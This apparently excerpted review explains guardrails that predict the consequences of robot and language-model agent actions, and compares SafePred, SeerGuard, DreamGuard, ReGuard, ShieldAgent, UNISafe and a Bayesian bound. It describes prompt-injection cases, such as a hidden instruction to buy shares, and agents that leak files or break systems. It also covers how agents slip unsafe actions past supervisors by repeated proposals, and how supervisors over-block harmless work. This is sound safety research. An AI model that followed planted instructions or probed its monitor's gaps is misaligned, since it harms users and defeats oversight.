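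A fallback policy can itself leave the agent stuck. If Chen and Nan's recovery policy had only pushed their robot arm straight back from the wall, the arm would have stayed on the near side, so they trained the policy to lift the arm as well. In one episode, the unsupervised arm pressed against the wall for 92 steps and ran out of time at step 150. From the same starting position, the supervised arm needed 18 small corrections and 7 steps under the recovery policy, and it placed the object after 64 steps without touching the wall.

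## Supervisors for language-model agents

A language-model agent acts on a computer by clicking, typing commands and sending messages. Its supervisor runs the same loop as a robot's, but almost every step is harder.

A wheeled robot's position and speed describe most of its state, whereas a computer's state includes files, accounts, permissions and data on other people's machines. The supervisor usually receives only the current screen, as an image or a text list of its buttons and fields.

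"Unsafe" is also harder to define. The rule may be a sentence such as "do not disclose confidential data", and whether an action breaks it can depend on what the user asked for. The user may have asked the agent to email a salary list to the accountant, but entering a different address would leak it. Attackers make the problem harder by hiding instructions in web pages or documents that the agent reads (prompt injection).

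The harm may also appear long after the action. *SAFEPRED* (Chen, Liao and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that changes a computer's main Python version to get one project running. The project works, but other programs that depend on the old version break, and fixing them may require reinstalling the system. *DreamGuard* (Lin, Yu and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that finds an internal file, moves it to a workspace folder and later creates a public link to it.

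These two examples need different kinds of supervision. The Python change does damage as soon as the agent makes it, so the supervisor has to predict its effects beforehand. Moving the internal file does not make a leak inevitable, so the supervisor can wait and block the public link, provided it keeps a record of where the file came from.

### A click that deletes a shared folder

Suppose an agent is asked to free space on a laptop. It selects a large folder called "Site plans" and presses Delete, and a confirmation box appears. The candidate action is clicking OK. Six colleagues share the folder, and deleting it from the laptop would delete it for all of them.

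SafePred, the guardrail built by Chen, Liao and colleagues, would handle the click like this.

1. It receives a text list of what is on the screen, the candidate click, the task, the safety rules, up to seven recent steps and the agent's current plan.
2. It predicts the short-term effect in words: the box closes and the folder disappears from the window.
3. It predicts the long-term effect: the laptop has more space, but six people lose their files, perhaps permanently.
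4. It compares both predictions with the rules and finds that the click breaks a rule against destroying other people's data. It gives the click a risk score of, say, 0.8.
5. In the paper's worked cases, the threshold is 0.7, so the guardrail blocks the click. It also writes advice, such as "remove only the local copy".
6. The agent revises its plan and proposes another action, which the guardrail checks in turn.

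To recognize that the click is dangerous, the supervisor has to know that the folder is shared. It can't tell this from the coordinates of the click or from the next screen, which would look the same if the folder were private. If the agent last saw the list of members ten steps ago, that information is no longer in the recent steps, and the guardrail may allow the click unless the screen or the plan still mentions sharing.

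A supervisor that judged only the next state would also have been right to let the agent press Delete earlier, because pressing it opened a dialog box with a Cancel button.

### Predicting consequences in words

SafePred's world model is a general-purpose language model (Qwen3-Max in the main tests) with a long set of instructions. It makes a single judgement about later effects and does not simulate the steps in between, because Chen, Liao and colleagues consider such simulations unreliable on a screen that an attacker can change at any moment.

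Another language model extracts the safety rules from written documents and merges duplicates. The system then adds a general rule that every action must serve the task. In two of the paper's four examples, the guardrail blocked an action only because the action broke this rule. One agent kept reopening the same bookmark dialog, and another was about to fix a security flaw in a way that would have broken the program. The other two examples involved more obvious risks. One was an e-mail to a stranger, prompted by a hidden instruction, and the other was a guessed administrator password.

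SafePred's evaluation used GPT-4o, a 2024 model, as the primary agent. The OS-Harm benchmark consists of desktop tasks that include prompt injections and opportunities for the agent to misbehave on its own. The WASP benchmark tests prompt injection on websites. The main competing method, HarmonyGuard, used Qwen3-Max and gave the agent corrective feedback, as SafePred did, but it judged actions only by the current situation.

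| Guardrail | OS-Harm: followed the rules | OS-Harm: completed the task | WASP: followed the rules | WASP: completed the task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 87.0% | 22.0% | 54.8% | 63.1% |
| Rules added to the agent's instructions | 92.0% | 17.0% | 89.3% | 61.9% |
| HarmonyGuard | 93.0% | 24.0% | 92.9% | 76.2% |
| SafePred | 99.0% | 35.0% | 97.6% | 97.6% |

SafePred has the best figures in every column, but the evidence on delayed harm is limited. The researchers classed 44 of the OS-Harm tasks as long-term risks. The agent followed the rules in 41 of them without a guardrail and in all 44 with SafePred. An agent with a general safety warning in its instructions also followed the rules in all 44, but it completed only one of the tasks.

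The paper lists SafePred's success rate on these long-term tasks as 35 per cent, but this repeats its overall figure. The paper's other numbers imply that the agent completed 11 of the 44 tasks with SafePred and 10 without a guardrail. Almost all the improvement came from the short-term tasks, where completions doubled from 12 to 24 out of 56.

SafePred recognised unsafe steps in recorded WASP runs only slightly more accurately than HarmonyGuard (90.6 per cent against 89.5). Its larger lead in live tasks is therefore probably due more to its advice and revised plans than to better detection.

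This supervision is slow. Average latency rose from 78.5 without a guardrail to 232.6 with SafePred, about the same as with HarmonyGuard. These figures are probably in seconds per task, though the paper gives no unit. A smaller version, SafePred-8B, was not much faster. The agent using it followed the rules in 94 per cent of OS-Harm tasks and completed 23 per cent. Those results may overstate its performance, because the model's training examples came from the same benchmark.

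*SeerGuard* (Yu, Yuan et al., 2026) uses written predictions to supervise agents that operate a phone. It first checks the user's instruction and refuses openly harmful requests. Then, for each action the agent proposes, a model with 8 billion parameters receives a screenshot and the action, predicts the next screen in words, labels the action safe or unsafe, and gives a reason. It uses text because generating an image of the next screen takes much more computation, and the visual details seldom matter for safety. If the label is "unsafe", SeerGuard ends the task without offering advice or a fallback.

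The researchers tested it on MobileSafetyBench, which has 150 risky tasks and 100 harmless ones. They summarise the results in weighted scores, one of which is

cost = αC + (1 − α)R,

where C is the share of risky tasks that the agent completed, R is the share of harmless tasks that it refused, and α sets how much the first kind of mistake counts. GPT-5.1 without a guardrail has a cost of 0.301 with α = 0.8 and 0.192 with α = 0.5. Solving the two equations gives C = 0.37 and R = 0.01. The table shows rates worked out in this way.

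| Primary agent | Risky tasks completed, alone | Risky tasks completed, with SeerGuard | Harmless tasks completed, alone | Harmless tasks completed, with SeerGuard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 37% | 13% | 92% | 65% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 46% | 16% | 93% | 69% |
| Qwen3-VL | 43% | 13% | 42% | 34% |

SeerGuard prevented about two-thirds of the risky completions, but it also reduced the useful work done by GPT-5.1 and Gemini by more than a quarter. Whether this is an improvement depends on how much weight is given to refusing risky tasks relative to completing harmless ones. Another of the paper's scores combines the two. For GPT-5.1, SeerGuard raised this score from 0.573 to 0.679 when a refusal counted four times as much as a completion, but lowered it from 0.703 to 0.668 when they counted equally.

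Checking the actions was far more useful than checking the instruction. With Qwen3-VL as the agent, the instruction check alone reduced the share of risky tasks completed from 43 to 38 per cent, while the action check alone reduced it to 13 per cent. This makes sense because Yu and colleagues found that 136 of the 150 risky tasks begin with an innocent instruction. In one task, the user asks the agent to read the latest post in a notes app, and the post contains a hidden instruction to buy 100 Nvidia shares.

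Some of the false blocks may come from the training data. In one synthetic example, the task is "Open the Amazon app and buy a white T-shirt", and a click on the checkout button is labelled unsafe as an unauthorised payment, even though the user asked for the purchase. A supervisor trained on such labels will tend to block payments the user wants.

On six sample tasks, SeerGuard took about 1.7 seconds to check each action. Across the full benchmark, the average task time with Qwen3-VL fell slightly, from 3.49 minutes to 3.35, because refusals ended some tasks early.

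### Predicting a compressed state

A delay of 1.7 seconds per action adds almost three minutes to a task of 100 actions. DreamGuard is much faster because it does not write out its prediction. It works like the latent world models used in robotics.

1. A small language model turns the task, the current observation and the candidate action into lists of 2,560 numbers.
2. A recurrent network combines these with a running summary of the earlier steps. The summary stays the same size however long the task becomes.
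3. The network predicts the compressed state that would follow the action.
4. Two further networks score this predicted state. One estimates immediate harm, and the other estimates risk that has been building up over several steps.
5. DreamGuard combines the scores and passes, holds or blocks the action.

The network for accumulated risk learns from labels that fade with distance from the accident. If an action comes d steps before the first harmful one, its label is

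y = exp(−(d − 1)/1.5)

for d up to 3, and 0 for earlier steps. In the example of the internal file, creating the public link is the harmful action and has a label of 1. Moving the file one step earlier also gets 1, and finding it two steps earlier gets 0.51.

At run time, the system combines the score for immediate harm, p₁, with a moving average of the accumulated risk, p₂, and its average over the last few steps, p₃. It uses a "noisy-or" rule, which in its usual form is

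S = 1 − (1 − w₁p₁)(1 − w₂p₂)(1 − w₃p₃),

where w₁, w₂ and w₃ are weights. With all weights at 1, scores of 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4 give S = 0.66, so several weak signs of danger can add up to a strong one. The system blocks the action if p₁ alone reaches one threshold and holds it if S reaches another.

Lin and colleagues set the thresholds by conformal prediction, as AnySafe does, using the highest score in each recorded safe run. This controls the share of safe tasks that trigger a false alarm, which matters more to a user than the share of actions that trigger one.

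The table shows the results on recorded runs from four benchmarks. SafetyDrift concerns risks that build up over several steps, while the others mostly concern immediate harm. Lin and colleagues trained DreamGuard and set its thresholds on separate SafetyDrift runs, then used the same thresholds on all four benchmarks.

| Benchmark | DreamGuard: unsafe runs caught | DreamGuard: false alarms on safe runs | SafePred: unsafe runs caught | SafePred: false alarms on safe runs |
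|---|---|---|---|---|
| SafetyDrift | 96.3% | 3.7% | 37.0% | 44.4% |
| AgentDojo | 76.9% | 29.4% | 33.5% | 5.1% |
| Agent Security Bench | 74.2% | 13.6% | 37.5% | 1.2% |
| ASSE-Security | 77.2% | 9.8% | 14.7% | 30.8% |

DreamGuard took between 16 and 34 milliseconds per check, and SafePred took between 7 and 19 seconds. The SafetyDrift percentages are consistent with a test of only 27 unsafe and 27 safe runs, in which DreamGuard misjudged one of each. On AgentDojo, DreamGuard raised a false alarm in nearly 3 out of 10 safe runs, so its thresholds did not carry over well.

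SafePred's figures here are far below those in its own paper, partly because the measures differ. Its paper reports how often agents follow the rules, so an agent that never attempts anything unsafe counts as a success. The figures here are the share of unsafe runs caught, which leaves such an agent out. They also come from recorded runs, in which the agent cannot act on SafePred's advice.

Lin and colleagues also ran a live test, in which GPT-5.1 used simulated tools for up to six steps. The test covered 48 unsafe cases and 52 harmless ones.

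| Guardrail | Unsafe cases handled safely (of 48) | Harmless tasks completed (of 52) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 9 | 49 |
| SafePred | 20 | 35 |
| TS-Guard | 32 | 47 |
| DreamGuard | 35 | 47 |

DreamGuard beat TS-Guard, a model trained to judge tool calls, by only three cases, and 13 of the 48 unsafe cases still ended badly. For this test the researchers allowed false alarms on up to 60 per cent of safe runs, but DreamGuard made the agent fail only two harmless tasks, so the setting was a poor guide to the actual rate.

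On SafetyDrift, DreamGuard intervened before the first harmful action in 96.3 per cent of unsafe runs, on average 3.6 steps ahead. Lin and colleagues count early intervention as an advantage, but stopping an agent when it first opens an internal file prevents any legitimate work with that file as well as the leak.

DreamGuard gives its operator scores but no explanation, and it can only stop the agent. SafePred can identify which rule an action would break and suggest another way to do the task.

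### How much the prediction helps

The clearest evidence comes from a version of DreamGuard that scored the current compressed state instead of the predicted one. On ASSE-Security, it detected about the same share of unsafe runs (76.1 per cent, against 77.2 per cent with prediction), but its false alarm rate rose from 9.8 to 25.4 per cent. Prediction therefore mainly reduced false alarms in this test.

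Removing DreamGuard's memory, a running summary of earlier steps, hurt its performance even more. Without it, DreamGuard caught every unsafe run but also raised an alarm on 74 per cent of the safe ones.

A supervisor needs more than accurate predictions, as Yu and colleagues showed when they compared SeerGuard's model with another called MobileWorld. Both models started from Qwen3-VL, but MobileWorld's training covered only changes on the screen, not safety. The researchers asked each model yes-or-no questions about the next screen, then tested it on 102 unsafe and 102 safe recorded runs.

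| Model | Correct answers about the next screen | Unsafe runs recognised |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL | 70.2% | 63.7% |
| MobileWorld | 71.4% | 51.0% |
| SeerGuard's model | 76.2% | 79.4% |

MobileWorld predicted screens slightly better than the original model but recognised fewer dangers. SeerGuard's model, whose training included examples of unsafe actions, did better at both. However, it flagged about 40 per cent of the safe runs, and its predictions were less accurate than those of people, who answered 83.2 per cent of the questions correctly.

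Training on safety labels also reduced false blocks. When the original Qwen3-VL served as both agent and supervisor, the agent completed 14 per cent of risky tasks and refused 29 per cent of harmless ones. With SeerGuard's trained model as supervisor, the agent completed 13 per cent of risky tasks and refused 17 per cent of harmless ones.

A supervisor that doesn't predict consequences can still do well on some tasks. Llama Guard 4, a content classifier that Lin and colleagues describe as broadly deployed, caught 67.4 per cent of the unsafe runs on AgentDojo, with a false-alarm rate of 6.3 per cent. Its combined score for missed hazards and false alarms there was better than DreamGuard's. But on SafetyDrift, where danger builds gradually, it caught 40.7 per cent of the unsafe runs and raised false alarms on 77.8 per cent of the safe ones, which is worse than guessing.

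### Learning to recover

A supervisor can reasonably end the task when a payment looks suspicious, but a language model that steers a car needs a fallback policy, as a robot does. *From Refusal to Recovery* (Pandya, Bland and colleagues, 2025) therefore trains a monitor and a fallback policy together, in a system called ReGuard. The paper appeared in the IASEAI conference proceedings in July 2026.

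ReGuard is a safety critic built from a 1-billion-parameter Llama model that reads a text description of the situation. It learns the discounted safety value function introduced earlier for robots. Its margin comes from real outcomes in a simulator, such as the distance to the nearest obstacle or the money left in a budget, rather than from a judgement of whether the agent's words look dangerous.

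A language model writes its action one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. ReGuard therefore treats each token as a small action, but the margin changes only after the text is complete and the action takes effect. During training, ReGuard chooses only from tokens that are plausible under the original model, because it might otherwise learn to produce gibberish that scores well.

At run time, ReGuard scores the agent's proposed action and, if the score is negative, replaces the action with one of its own. ReGuard needs a description of the situation and the proposed action but no access to the agent's weights, so the same guardrail can supervise different agents.

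In the first test, a car travelled at a constant 10 m/s past two obstacles. Every half second, the model chose to steer left, straight or right. The table shows how each system did when it drove the whole way itself.

| Driver | Reached the goal safely | Crashed or left the road |
|---|---|---|
| Policy with exact positions instead of text | 85.2% | 13.2% |
| ReGuard | 77.3% | 18.8% |
| Llama trained on another language model's safety judgements | 44.4% | 55.6% |
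| GPT-5 with minimal reasoning | 39.5% | 59.4% |
| GPT-4o | 31.7% | 68.2% |

Training on outcomes thus gave a small model a large advantage over much bigger models that had no special training. The large gap between ReGuard and the model in the third row shows how much the training signal matters, since that model was trained on opinions about safety rather than on crashes. ReGuard was worse at monitoring than at driving. Its monitor approved 99 per cent of the actions after which its fallback could keep the car safe, but it overestimated the fallback's ability to recover and also approved 44 per cent of the actions after which the fallback failed.

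Pandya and colleagues then used ReGuard to supervise three Llama models of different sizes, and with each it achieved a higher success rate than any rival guardrail. One rival combined a good recovery policy with a classifier trained to recognise whether the next action would cause a crash. It hardly improved the success rate, because the classifier flagged the danger only when it was too late to steer away. This shows that language-model agents, like robots, can end up in doomed states.

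The second test used a shopping site, where the agent had to bring a cart below a 50-dollar budget by removing at most five items. ReGuard succeeded from seven of eight starting carts, and the original small model succeeded from five. GPT-4o also succeeded from seven, without special training. Eight carts are too few for firm conclusions, but the result suggests that a large general model may already be able to recover in familiar settings.

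In the third test, ReGuard could only advise a driver played by another language model. When it gave advice only at moments it judged dangerous, the share of safe arrivals rose from 44.9 to 64.2 per cent. With a driver who responded only to urgent advice, the share rose from 26.4 to 41.6 per cent, and ReGuard learned to stress the danger and write its instructions in capital letters. ReGuard was given the direction the car should turn, so this test measured how well it could persuade a driver, not whether it could find the safe route.

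ReGuard needed 66 to 150 hours of training on one graphics card for each setting, and a simulator that reliably reports failures. ReGuard's definition of failure stays fixed after training. To protect the shared folder, a designer would have to build a simulated office in which deletions affect colleagues, and find a number that measures how close the agent is to losing their files.

### Checking actions against explicit rules

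Some guardrails rely on written rules instead of predicting the next state. *SHIELDAGENT* (Chen, Kang and Li, 2025) describes a guardrail that converts laws, company policies and user requirements into rules that software can check.

Before the agent starts work, GPT-4o extracts the individual rules and writes them in temporal logic. It then splits vague rules into simpler ones and merges duplicates, and a person may review the result. The system groups the rules by the type of action they concern, so a deletion triggers only the rules about deletions.

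When the agent proposes an action, ShieldAgent looks up the relevant rules and uses tools to establish the facts they mention. For the shared folder, it might have to find out whether other people use the folder and whether they have agreed to the deletion. It then checks the rules against these facts.

Each rule r has a weight θᵣ, because some rules matter more than others and some may be inaccurate. The system compares two situations that differ only in whether the agent carries out the action. It gives each one a probability proportional to

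exp(sum of θᵣ over all rules that hold),

and allows the action only if the probability with the action minus the probability without it is at least ε.

Suppose the only relevant rule is "delete a shared folder only if everyone has agreed", with a weight of 2, and nobody has agreed. Deleting the folder breaks the rule and gives a sum of 0, while leaving it alone gives a sum of 2. If these are the only two possibilities, their probabilities are 0.12 and 0.88, a difference of −0.76. With ε = −0.1, ShieldAgent blocks the click. An action that breaks no rule has a difference of 0 and goes ahead.

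Chen, Kang and Li report that ShieldAgent identified 90.1 per cent of rule violations with a false-positive rate of 4.8 per cent. It outperformed the best earlier guardrail by 11.3 per cent on their own benchmark of web tasks and by an average of 7.4 per cent on three others. These results cannot be compared directly with those of the predictive systems, which were tested on different tasks.

ShieldAgent does not offer the guarantee of a formal shield, despite its name and its use of temporal logic, because language models write its rules and help establish the facts, and either step can go wrong. Its advantage is that it can name the rule an action breaks. If the rule is mistaken, ShieldAgent's owner can correct it without retraining a world model.

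Its weakness is that somebody must anticipate the kind of action that causes the harm. Suppose the agent moves the shared folder to a private drive instead of deleting it. The six colleagues still lose their files, but a rule about deletions does not apply. A predictive guardrail could block both actions with one rule against depriving other people of their data, as long as its world model can predict what happens to a shared folder when somebody moves it.

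## When the supervisor's prediction is wrong

Suppose the warehouse robot proposes a move, the sentinel allows it, and the robot slides into a rack of shelves. Several errors could have caused this accident.

| Error | What happened in the warehouse | Repair |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong reading of the present | The camera image was three seconds old, and oil had since reached the next cell | Reject images that are too old |
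| Wrong prediction | The image was correct, but worn tyres slid further than the model predicted | Measure the sliding distance again and update the model |
| Wrong definition of "unsafe" | The sentinel predicted contact with the edge of the spill, but its rule covered only cells with oil in the middle | Correct the rule |
| Hazard unknown to both robot and sentinel | A new floor polish looked like dry concrete but was as slippery as oil | Learn from the accident |

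*Towards Safe World Models*, a review of 163 works, attributes a failure to the earliest safety-relevant error. If an outdated image leads to a wrong prediction, the image counts as the error. To find the earliest error, an engineer needs the timestamped image, the state the sentinel inferred from it, the prediction, and the command the motors carried out.

Without these records, comparing the predicted outcome with the real one shows only that something went wrong. An outdated image, a shove from a forklift and a late command can all produce the same discrepancy. An engineer who always attributes the discrepancy to the model may retrain a correct model on misleading data and make it worse.

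### What researchers have established about these errors

Most of the evidence in *Towards Safe World Models* comes from simulated tasks. It confirms that errors grow as a model predicts further ahead, and that a model with good average scores can still rank the available actions in the wrong order, as in Bolla's experiments.

There is also good evidence that searching for the action with the best predicted outcome makes a model's errors more harmful. The search favours actions whose outcomes the model predicts too optimistically. A similar problem arises with a sentinel if the agent can propose another action after each veto. If the sentinel misses 5 per cent of unsafe actions and its errors are independent, an agent that proposes 14 different unsafe actions has a 51 per cent chance of getting at least one through. The agent that found a gap in its Blocker in Road Runner searched in much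 the same way, though over millions of frames.

There is less evidence on whether a model's confidence is accurate for rare hazards. A model can be well calibrated on average, so that events it rates at 10 per cent happen about one time in ten, and still be badly overconfident just before a collision. Average scores barely reflect this error because collisions make up so little of the data.

Detecting an error is also easier than preventing its consequences. One experiment in the review used a world model to detect unexpected forces on a real quadcopter by comparing the model's predictions with what happened, but it did not test whether the warning came early enough to save the aircraft. The review found few studies that trace an error from a sensor or a memory to a physical accident, and little evidence on whether a system stays safe after repeated updates.

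Someone can also mislead a supervisor deliberately, and good results against accidental errors do not show that it would withstand an attack.

### Rare hazards and the choice of threshold

Suppose a robot proposes 10,000 actions, 10 of which are unsafe. Its sentinel catches 95 per cent of the unsafe actions and wrongly blocks 2 per cent of the safe ones. The expected results are

correct vetoes: 10 × 0.95 = 9.5

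false blocks: 9,990 × 0.02 ≈ 200.

Only about one veto in 22 stops a real danger, even though the sentinel classifies 98 per cent of safe actions correctly. Safe actions are so much more common than dangerous ones that the 2 per cent it misclassifies account for most of the vetoes.

If the sentinel's errors are independent, the probability that it misses at least one of the ten unsafe actions is

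1 − 0.95¹⁰ ≈ 0.40.

The sentinel still reduces the expected number of unsafe actions the robot carries out from 10 to 0.5. But the robot has a 40 per cent chance of carrying out at least one, and a single unsafe action may be enough to injure somebody.

The errors may not be independent. If all ten unsafe actions involve the same spill behind the same shelf, the sentinel may catch all of them or none. The chance of any miss is then only 5 per cent, but a miss means ten unsafe actions instead of one. A second supervisor that uses the same camera would help little, because the shelf blocks its view too.

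The designer can catch more hazards by lowering the risk score at which the sentinel blocks an action. To see the cost, assume that the scores of safe and unsafe actions follow two bell curves of equal width, placed so that one threshold gives the 95 and 2 per cent above. Other thresholds then give these results:

| Unsafe actions caught | Safe actions blocked | False blocks in 10,000 actions | Chance that at least one hazard gets through |
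|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 0.2% | about 20 | 89% |
| 95% | 2% | about 200 | 40% |
| 99% | 8.5% | about 850 | 10% |
| 99.9% | 27% | about 2,700 | 1% |

To reduce its chance of missing a hazard from 40 to 1 per cent, the supervisor has to block more than a quarter of all safe actions. Real scores will not follow these curves exactly, but lowering the threshold can never reduce the number of safe actions blocked.

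The harm from false blocks depends on what happens after each one. If the robot waits half a second each time, 200 false blocks delay it by 100 seconds. If each one takes two minutes of an operator's time, 200 take more than six and a half hours, and the operator may well start approving everything without looking.

A more accurate predictor reduces both the number of safe actions the supervisor blocks and the number of unsafe ones it allows. If the agent avoids most hazards by itself, the supervisor also has fewer to miss.

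The 95 per cent figure is hard to establish because measuring it requires many unsafe actions. Suppose an engineer tests the sentinel on 10,000 ordinary actions, of which ten are unsafe, and it catches all ten. A sentinel that catches only 74 per cent of unsafe actions would still have a 5 per cent chance of this result. *Towards Safe World Models* therefore recommends reporting the number of dangerous situations in a test as well as the number of accidents, since having no accidents in very few dangerous situations is weak evidence that the real risk is low.

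### Treating unfamiliar predictions as unsafe

A learned world model returns a prediction even for situations unlike anything in its training data. In *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures*, Seo, Nakamura and Bajcsy (2025) trained a world model of a simulated car on data with no examples of the car entering one of the two forbidden areas. When they used the model to predict what would happen if the car drove into that area, the predicted position jumped to a safe place outside it. A supervisor that relied on this prediction would let the car drive in.

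Their filter, UNISafe, treats such predictions as dangerous. It adds an ensemble, a group of separately initialised networks that all learn to predict the next latent state from the current one and the action. Where there is plenty of training data, the networks tend to agree. Where there is little, they tend to disagree. The filter measures the disagreement as

u = H(average of the predictions) − average of H(each prediction),

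where each prediction is a probability distribution and H is its entropy, a measure of how spread out it is.

The subtraction separates uncertainty due to a lack of data from uncertainty due to chance. Suppose all the networks predict that a robot on a thin film of oil has a 3 per cent chance of sliding. Their average is the same as each prediction, so u is zero. The outcome is uncertain, but more data would not reduce that uncertainty. If some networks predict that the robot will certainly slide and others that it certainly won't, each prediction has no spread, but their average does, so u is large.

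The filter then changes the safety margin from ℓ(s) to

min{ ℓ(s), κ(ε − u) },

where s is the latent state, ε is a threshold and κ is a positive constant. The new margin is negative if the state is unsafe or if the disagreement exceeds ε. Seo and colleagues put this margin into the same discounted Bellman equation as before. The filter therefore also blocks actions after which the robot could no longer avoid an unfamiliar situation, and the fallback policy learns to return to familiar ones.

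The researchers set ε with conformal prediction on recordings held back from training. They choose a value that most of these recordings stay below nearly all the time. This limits how often the filter will mistake familiar situations for unfamiliar ones. It doesn't guarantee that the filter will recognize unfamiliar situations, because the method has no examples of hazards that nobody has recorded.

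In one test, the filter learned where the danger began even though the car never entered the forbidden area during the 1,000 safe drives in the training data. The table compares the filter's classifications with exact values computed on a grid and shows the effect of changing the threshold.

| Threshold | Safe states recognised as safe | Unsafe states recognised as unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| ε − 0.3 | 85% | 96% |
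| ε, set by conformal prediction | 93% | 95% |
| ε + 0.3 | 98% | 43% |

Lowering the threshold doubled the share of safe states that the filter rejected but hardly improved its detection of unsafe ones. Raising it by the same amount made the filter miss more than half of the unsafe states. Another version, which checked only whether the predicted state looked familiar, detected just 56 per cent of unsafe states. In the jumping car example, the world model had replaced an unfamiliar outcome with a familiar one, which explains why this check missed so many.

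The researchers also tested the filter on a simulated robot arm that had to pull the middle block out of a stack of three while the top block stayed on the bottom one. The training data contained 3,000 recordings of both successes and failures. The results cover 1,000 starting positions.

| Filter | Success | Failure | Ran out of time | Actions replaced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 58% | 41% | 1% | 0% |
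| Blocks only predicted failures | 68% | 30% | 1% | 7% |
| UNISafe | 72% | 20% | 8% | 38% |
| UNISafe with a measure that does not separate ignorance from chance | 54% | 18% | 28% | 51% |

UNISafe halved the failure rate and raised the success rate, but it replaced more than a third of the robot's actions, and one attempt in five still failed. The version in the last row had slightly fewer failures but stopped the arm from finishing more than a quarter of its attempts. Another version learned only from successful attempts and treated everything else as unfamiliar. 28 per cent of attempts failed with it, so measuring unfamiliarity did not make up for the missing examples of failure.

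A real robot arm had to pull a block from a Jenga tower and place it on top. The world model learned from 720 recordings, 90 of which ended in failure. The researchers then replayed 50 sequences of commands that had made the tower collapse. Fewer towers fell with UNISafe than with the filter that blocked only predicted failures.

Seo and colleagues point out that a prediction can be wrong even in familiar situations. The floor polish, for example, looks like dry concrete, which appears thousands of times in the training data, so the networks all predict that the robot will keep its grip. Their disagreement is close to zero, so the filter allows the move. The method can detect an unknown hazard only if the situation differs from the training data in a way that the encoder preserves. The researchers also assume that the robot starts in a safe and familiar state, and that no unknown disturbances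 or visual distractions appear while it works.

### Using the most cautious plausible theory

UNISafe blocks an action when its predictions disagree too much, regardless of what they predict. A supervisor could instead estimate how dangerous the action would be under each plausible explanation of the data. In *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024) use this idea to derive an upper limit on the probability of harm when nobody knows the correct model of the world.

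Each possible model is a theory, τ. Before it sees any data, the supervisor gives every theory a prior probability P(τ). After observing data D, it calculates the posterior probability

P(τ | D) ∝ P(τ) × P(D | τ),

where P(D | τ) is the probability of the data if the theory is true. A theory gains weight when it predicts the observations better than its rivals do.

Suppose the warehouse camera shows a dark patch in front of the robot, and there are three theories about it.

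| Theory | Posterior probability | Probability of an accident if the robot drives over it |
|---|---|---|
| The patch is a shadow | 0.90 | 0 |
| The patch is water | 0.08 | 0.10 |
| The patch is oil | 0.02 | 0.90 |

The obvious method is to average the accident probabilities, weighted by the posteriors. This gives 0.026, so a supervisor with a limit of 0.05 lets the robot proceed. But if the patch is oil, the probability of an accident is 0.90.

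The cautious method sorts the theories from most to least probable. It keeps a theory if its posterior is at least α times the combined posterior of that theory and all those above it, where α is a number between 0 and 1. The supervisor uses the highest accident probability among the theories it has kept. With α = 0.01, it keeps the oil theory because that theory's posterior, 0.02, is more than 0.01 times the combined posterior of 1. The estimated risk is 0.90, so the supervisor vetoes the move. With α = 0.1, it keeps only the shadow theory, estimates no risk and allows the move.

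Bengio and colleagues prove that the cautious estimate is usually high enough. Let τ\* be the true theory and δ the acceptable probability that the guarantee fails. If α < δ × P(τ\*), then with probability at least 1 − δ, the inequality

P(harm | τ\*, D, a) ≤ max over kept theories τ of P(harm | τ, D, a)

holds for every action a at every step.

The proof shows that misleading data can lower the posterior of the true theory but are unlikely to lower it far. If the data come from the true theory, 1 divided by its posterior does not rise on average. It behaves like a gambler's money in a fair game, where the chance of ever reaching 20 times the stake is at most 1 in 20. Likewise, the probability that the posterior ever falls below δ times the theory's prior is at most δ. If it never falls that far, it stays above α, so the supervisor keeps the true theory, and the maximum is at least the risk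 under that theory.

Bengio and colleagues also give a simpler rule for observations that are independent and all come from the same distribution. The supervisor multiplies each theory's posterior by the probability of an accident under that theory, then uses the theory with the largest product. In the example, that is the oil theory, with a product of 0.018. With enough data, the accident probability under the chosen theory is at least as high as the true one. But the result does not specify how much data is enough. An agent's observations are also rarely independent, because what it does now affects what it observes next.

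The main bound does not require independent observations, but it does require the true theory to be on a finite or countably infinite list of theories, with a prior above zero. The designer must choose α without knowing that prior. The supervisor must also calculate the posteriors correctly, which is not yet practical for a realistic model of the world.

The guarantee leads to many false blocks. If the true theory has a prior of 1 in 1,000 and the designer wants 95 per cent confidence, α has to be below 0.00005. The supervisor can then block an action because of a theory with a posterior of only 1 in 10,000, even if every more probable theory predicts no harm. Bengio and colleagues list this excess caution as an open problem, since some simple theories may fit any amount of data and still predict harm from harmless actions.

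They showed the effect in an experiment where an agent chose repeatedly among ten options, each with ten yes-or-no features. A hidden list determined which features added to an option's reward, and each reward also varied at random. If a reward exceeded a set limit, the game "exploded" and ended, so the most rewarding options were also the most dangerous. A game lasted at most 25 steps, and the researchers ran 10,000 games for each setting.

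There were 1,024 possible hidden lists, all equally likely at the start, so 95 per cent confidence again required an α of about 0.00005. With α close to 0, the supervisor blocked almost every action, so the agent had few explosions but earned little. Explosions were frequent with α close to 1, because the supervisor rarely blocked anything. With values in between, it sometimes did slightly better than the simple weighted average and sometimes slightly worse. In this game, the cautious method's only clear practical advantage over the average was its guarantee, which required an α so low that the agent could hardly act.

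The researchers also tested a supervisor that knew the hidden list and so estimated every risk correctly. It still allowed many explosions when its limit was a 10 per cent risk per action, because taking that risk 25 times gives a 93 per cent chance of at least one explosion.

None of these settings can make up for a theory missing from the list. For example, if no theory on the list allows for an invisible slippery polish, the supervisor's predictions will not account for it, however small α is.

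### Learning from the first catastrophe

If the designer has not foreseen a hazard and neither the agent nor the supervisor can predict it, the first evidence of it may be an accident. The supervisor can learn from the accident, but it needs examples, and a better supervisor gets fewer of them because it misses fewer unsafe actions. If 10 in 10,000 proposed actions are unsafe and the supervisor misses 5 per cent of them, it misses one unsafe action in every 20,000 proposed actions, on average.

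False vetoes are also harder to discover than missed hazards. A missed hazard leads to an accident that engineers can investigate, but a vetoed action never takes place, so nobody finds out whether it would have been safe. In the example with 10,000 actions, about 200 of the roughly 209 vetoes are false, but engineers can't tell from the log which ones. For this reason, He and colleagues left their shield off at the start of training. Engineers can later test a supervisor's vetoes in a simulator or in a place where accidents do no damage.

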